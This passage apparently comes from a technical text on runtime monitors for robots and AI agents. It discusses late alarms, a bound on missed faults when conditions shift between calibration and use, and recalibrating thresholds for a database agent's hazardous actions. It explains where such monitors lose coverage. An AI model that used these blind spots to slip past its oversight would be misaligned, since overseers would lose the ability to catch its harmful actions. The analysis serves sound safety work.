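Whether an alarm comes in time depends on what the operators can do in response. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted 66 of one robot's failed runs from many intermediate points. In 14 of them, they found a point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of succeeding if it carried on. Adding a scripted recovery movement raised the number to 34. A tester who counts late alarms as misses would therefore get a different miss rate if the operators changed their response.

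Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, work out how much protection a threshold can lose in a new setting. Their alarm watches for faults in a perception system, and they set its threshold using n examples of such faults. If δ is the intended miss rate, then

probability of missing a fault ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

where D is the total variation distance between the conditions in which faults occur during calibration and in use. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any event. With a target of 5%, 99 example faults and no change in conditions, the limit is 6%. If hazardous actions by the database agent became ten times as common, their share of harmful mispredictions would rise from 50% to 91%. D would be at least 0.41, and the limit would rise to at least 47%. The miss rate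 would actually fall in this case, but the limit has to allow for changes in the other direction.

Sinha and colleagues reset the threshold using trial runs in the new conditions, which takes far less data than retraining the perception system. For a 5% target, the method needs at least 20 example faults, because with fewer it always raises an alarm. Collecting 20 harmful mispredictions from the database agent would take about 50,000 random actions, all correctly labelled.
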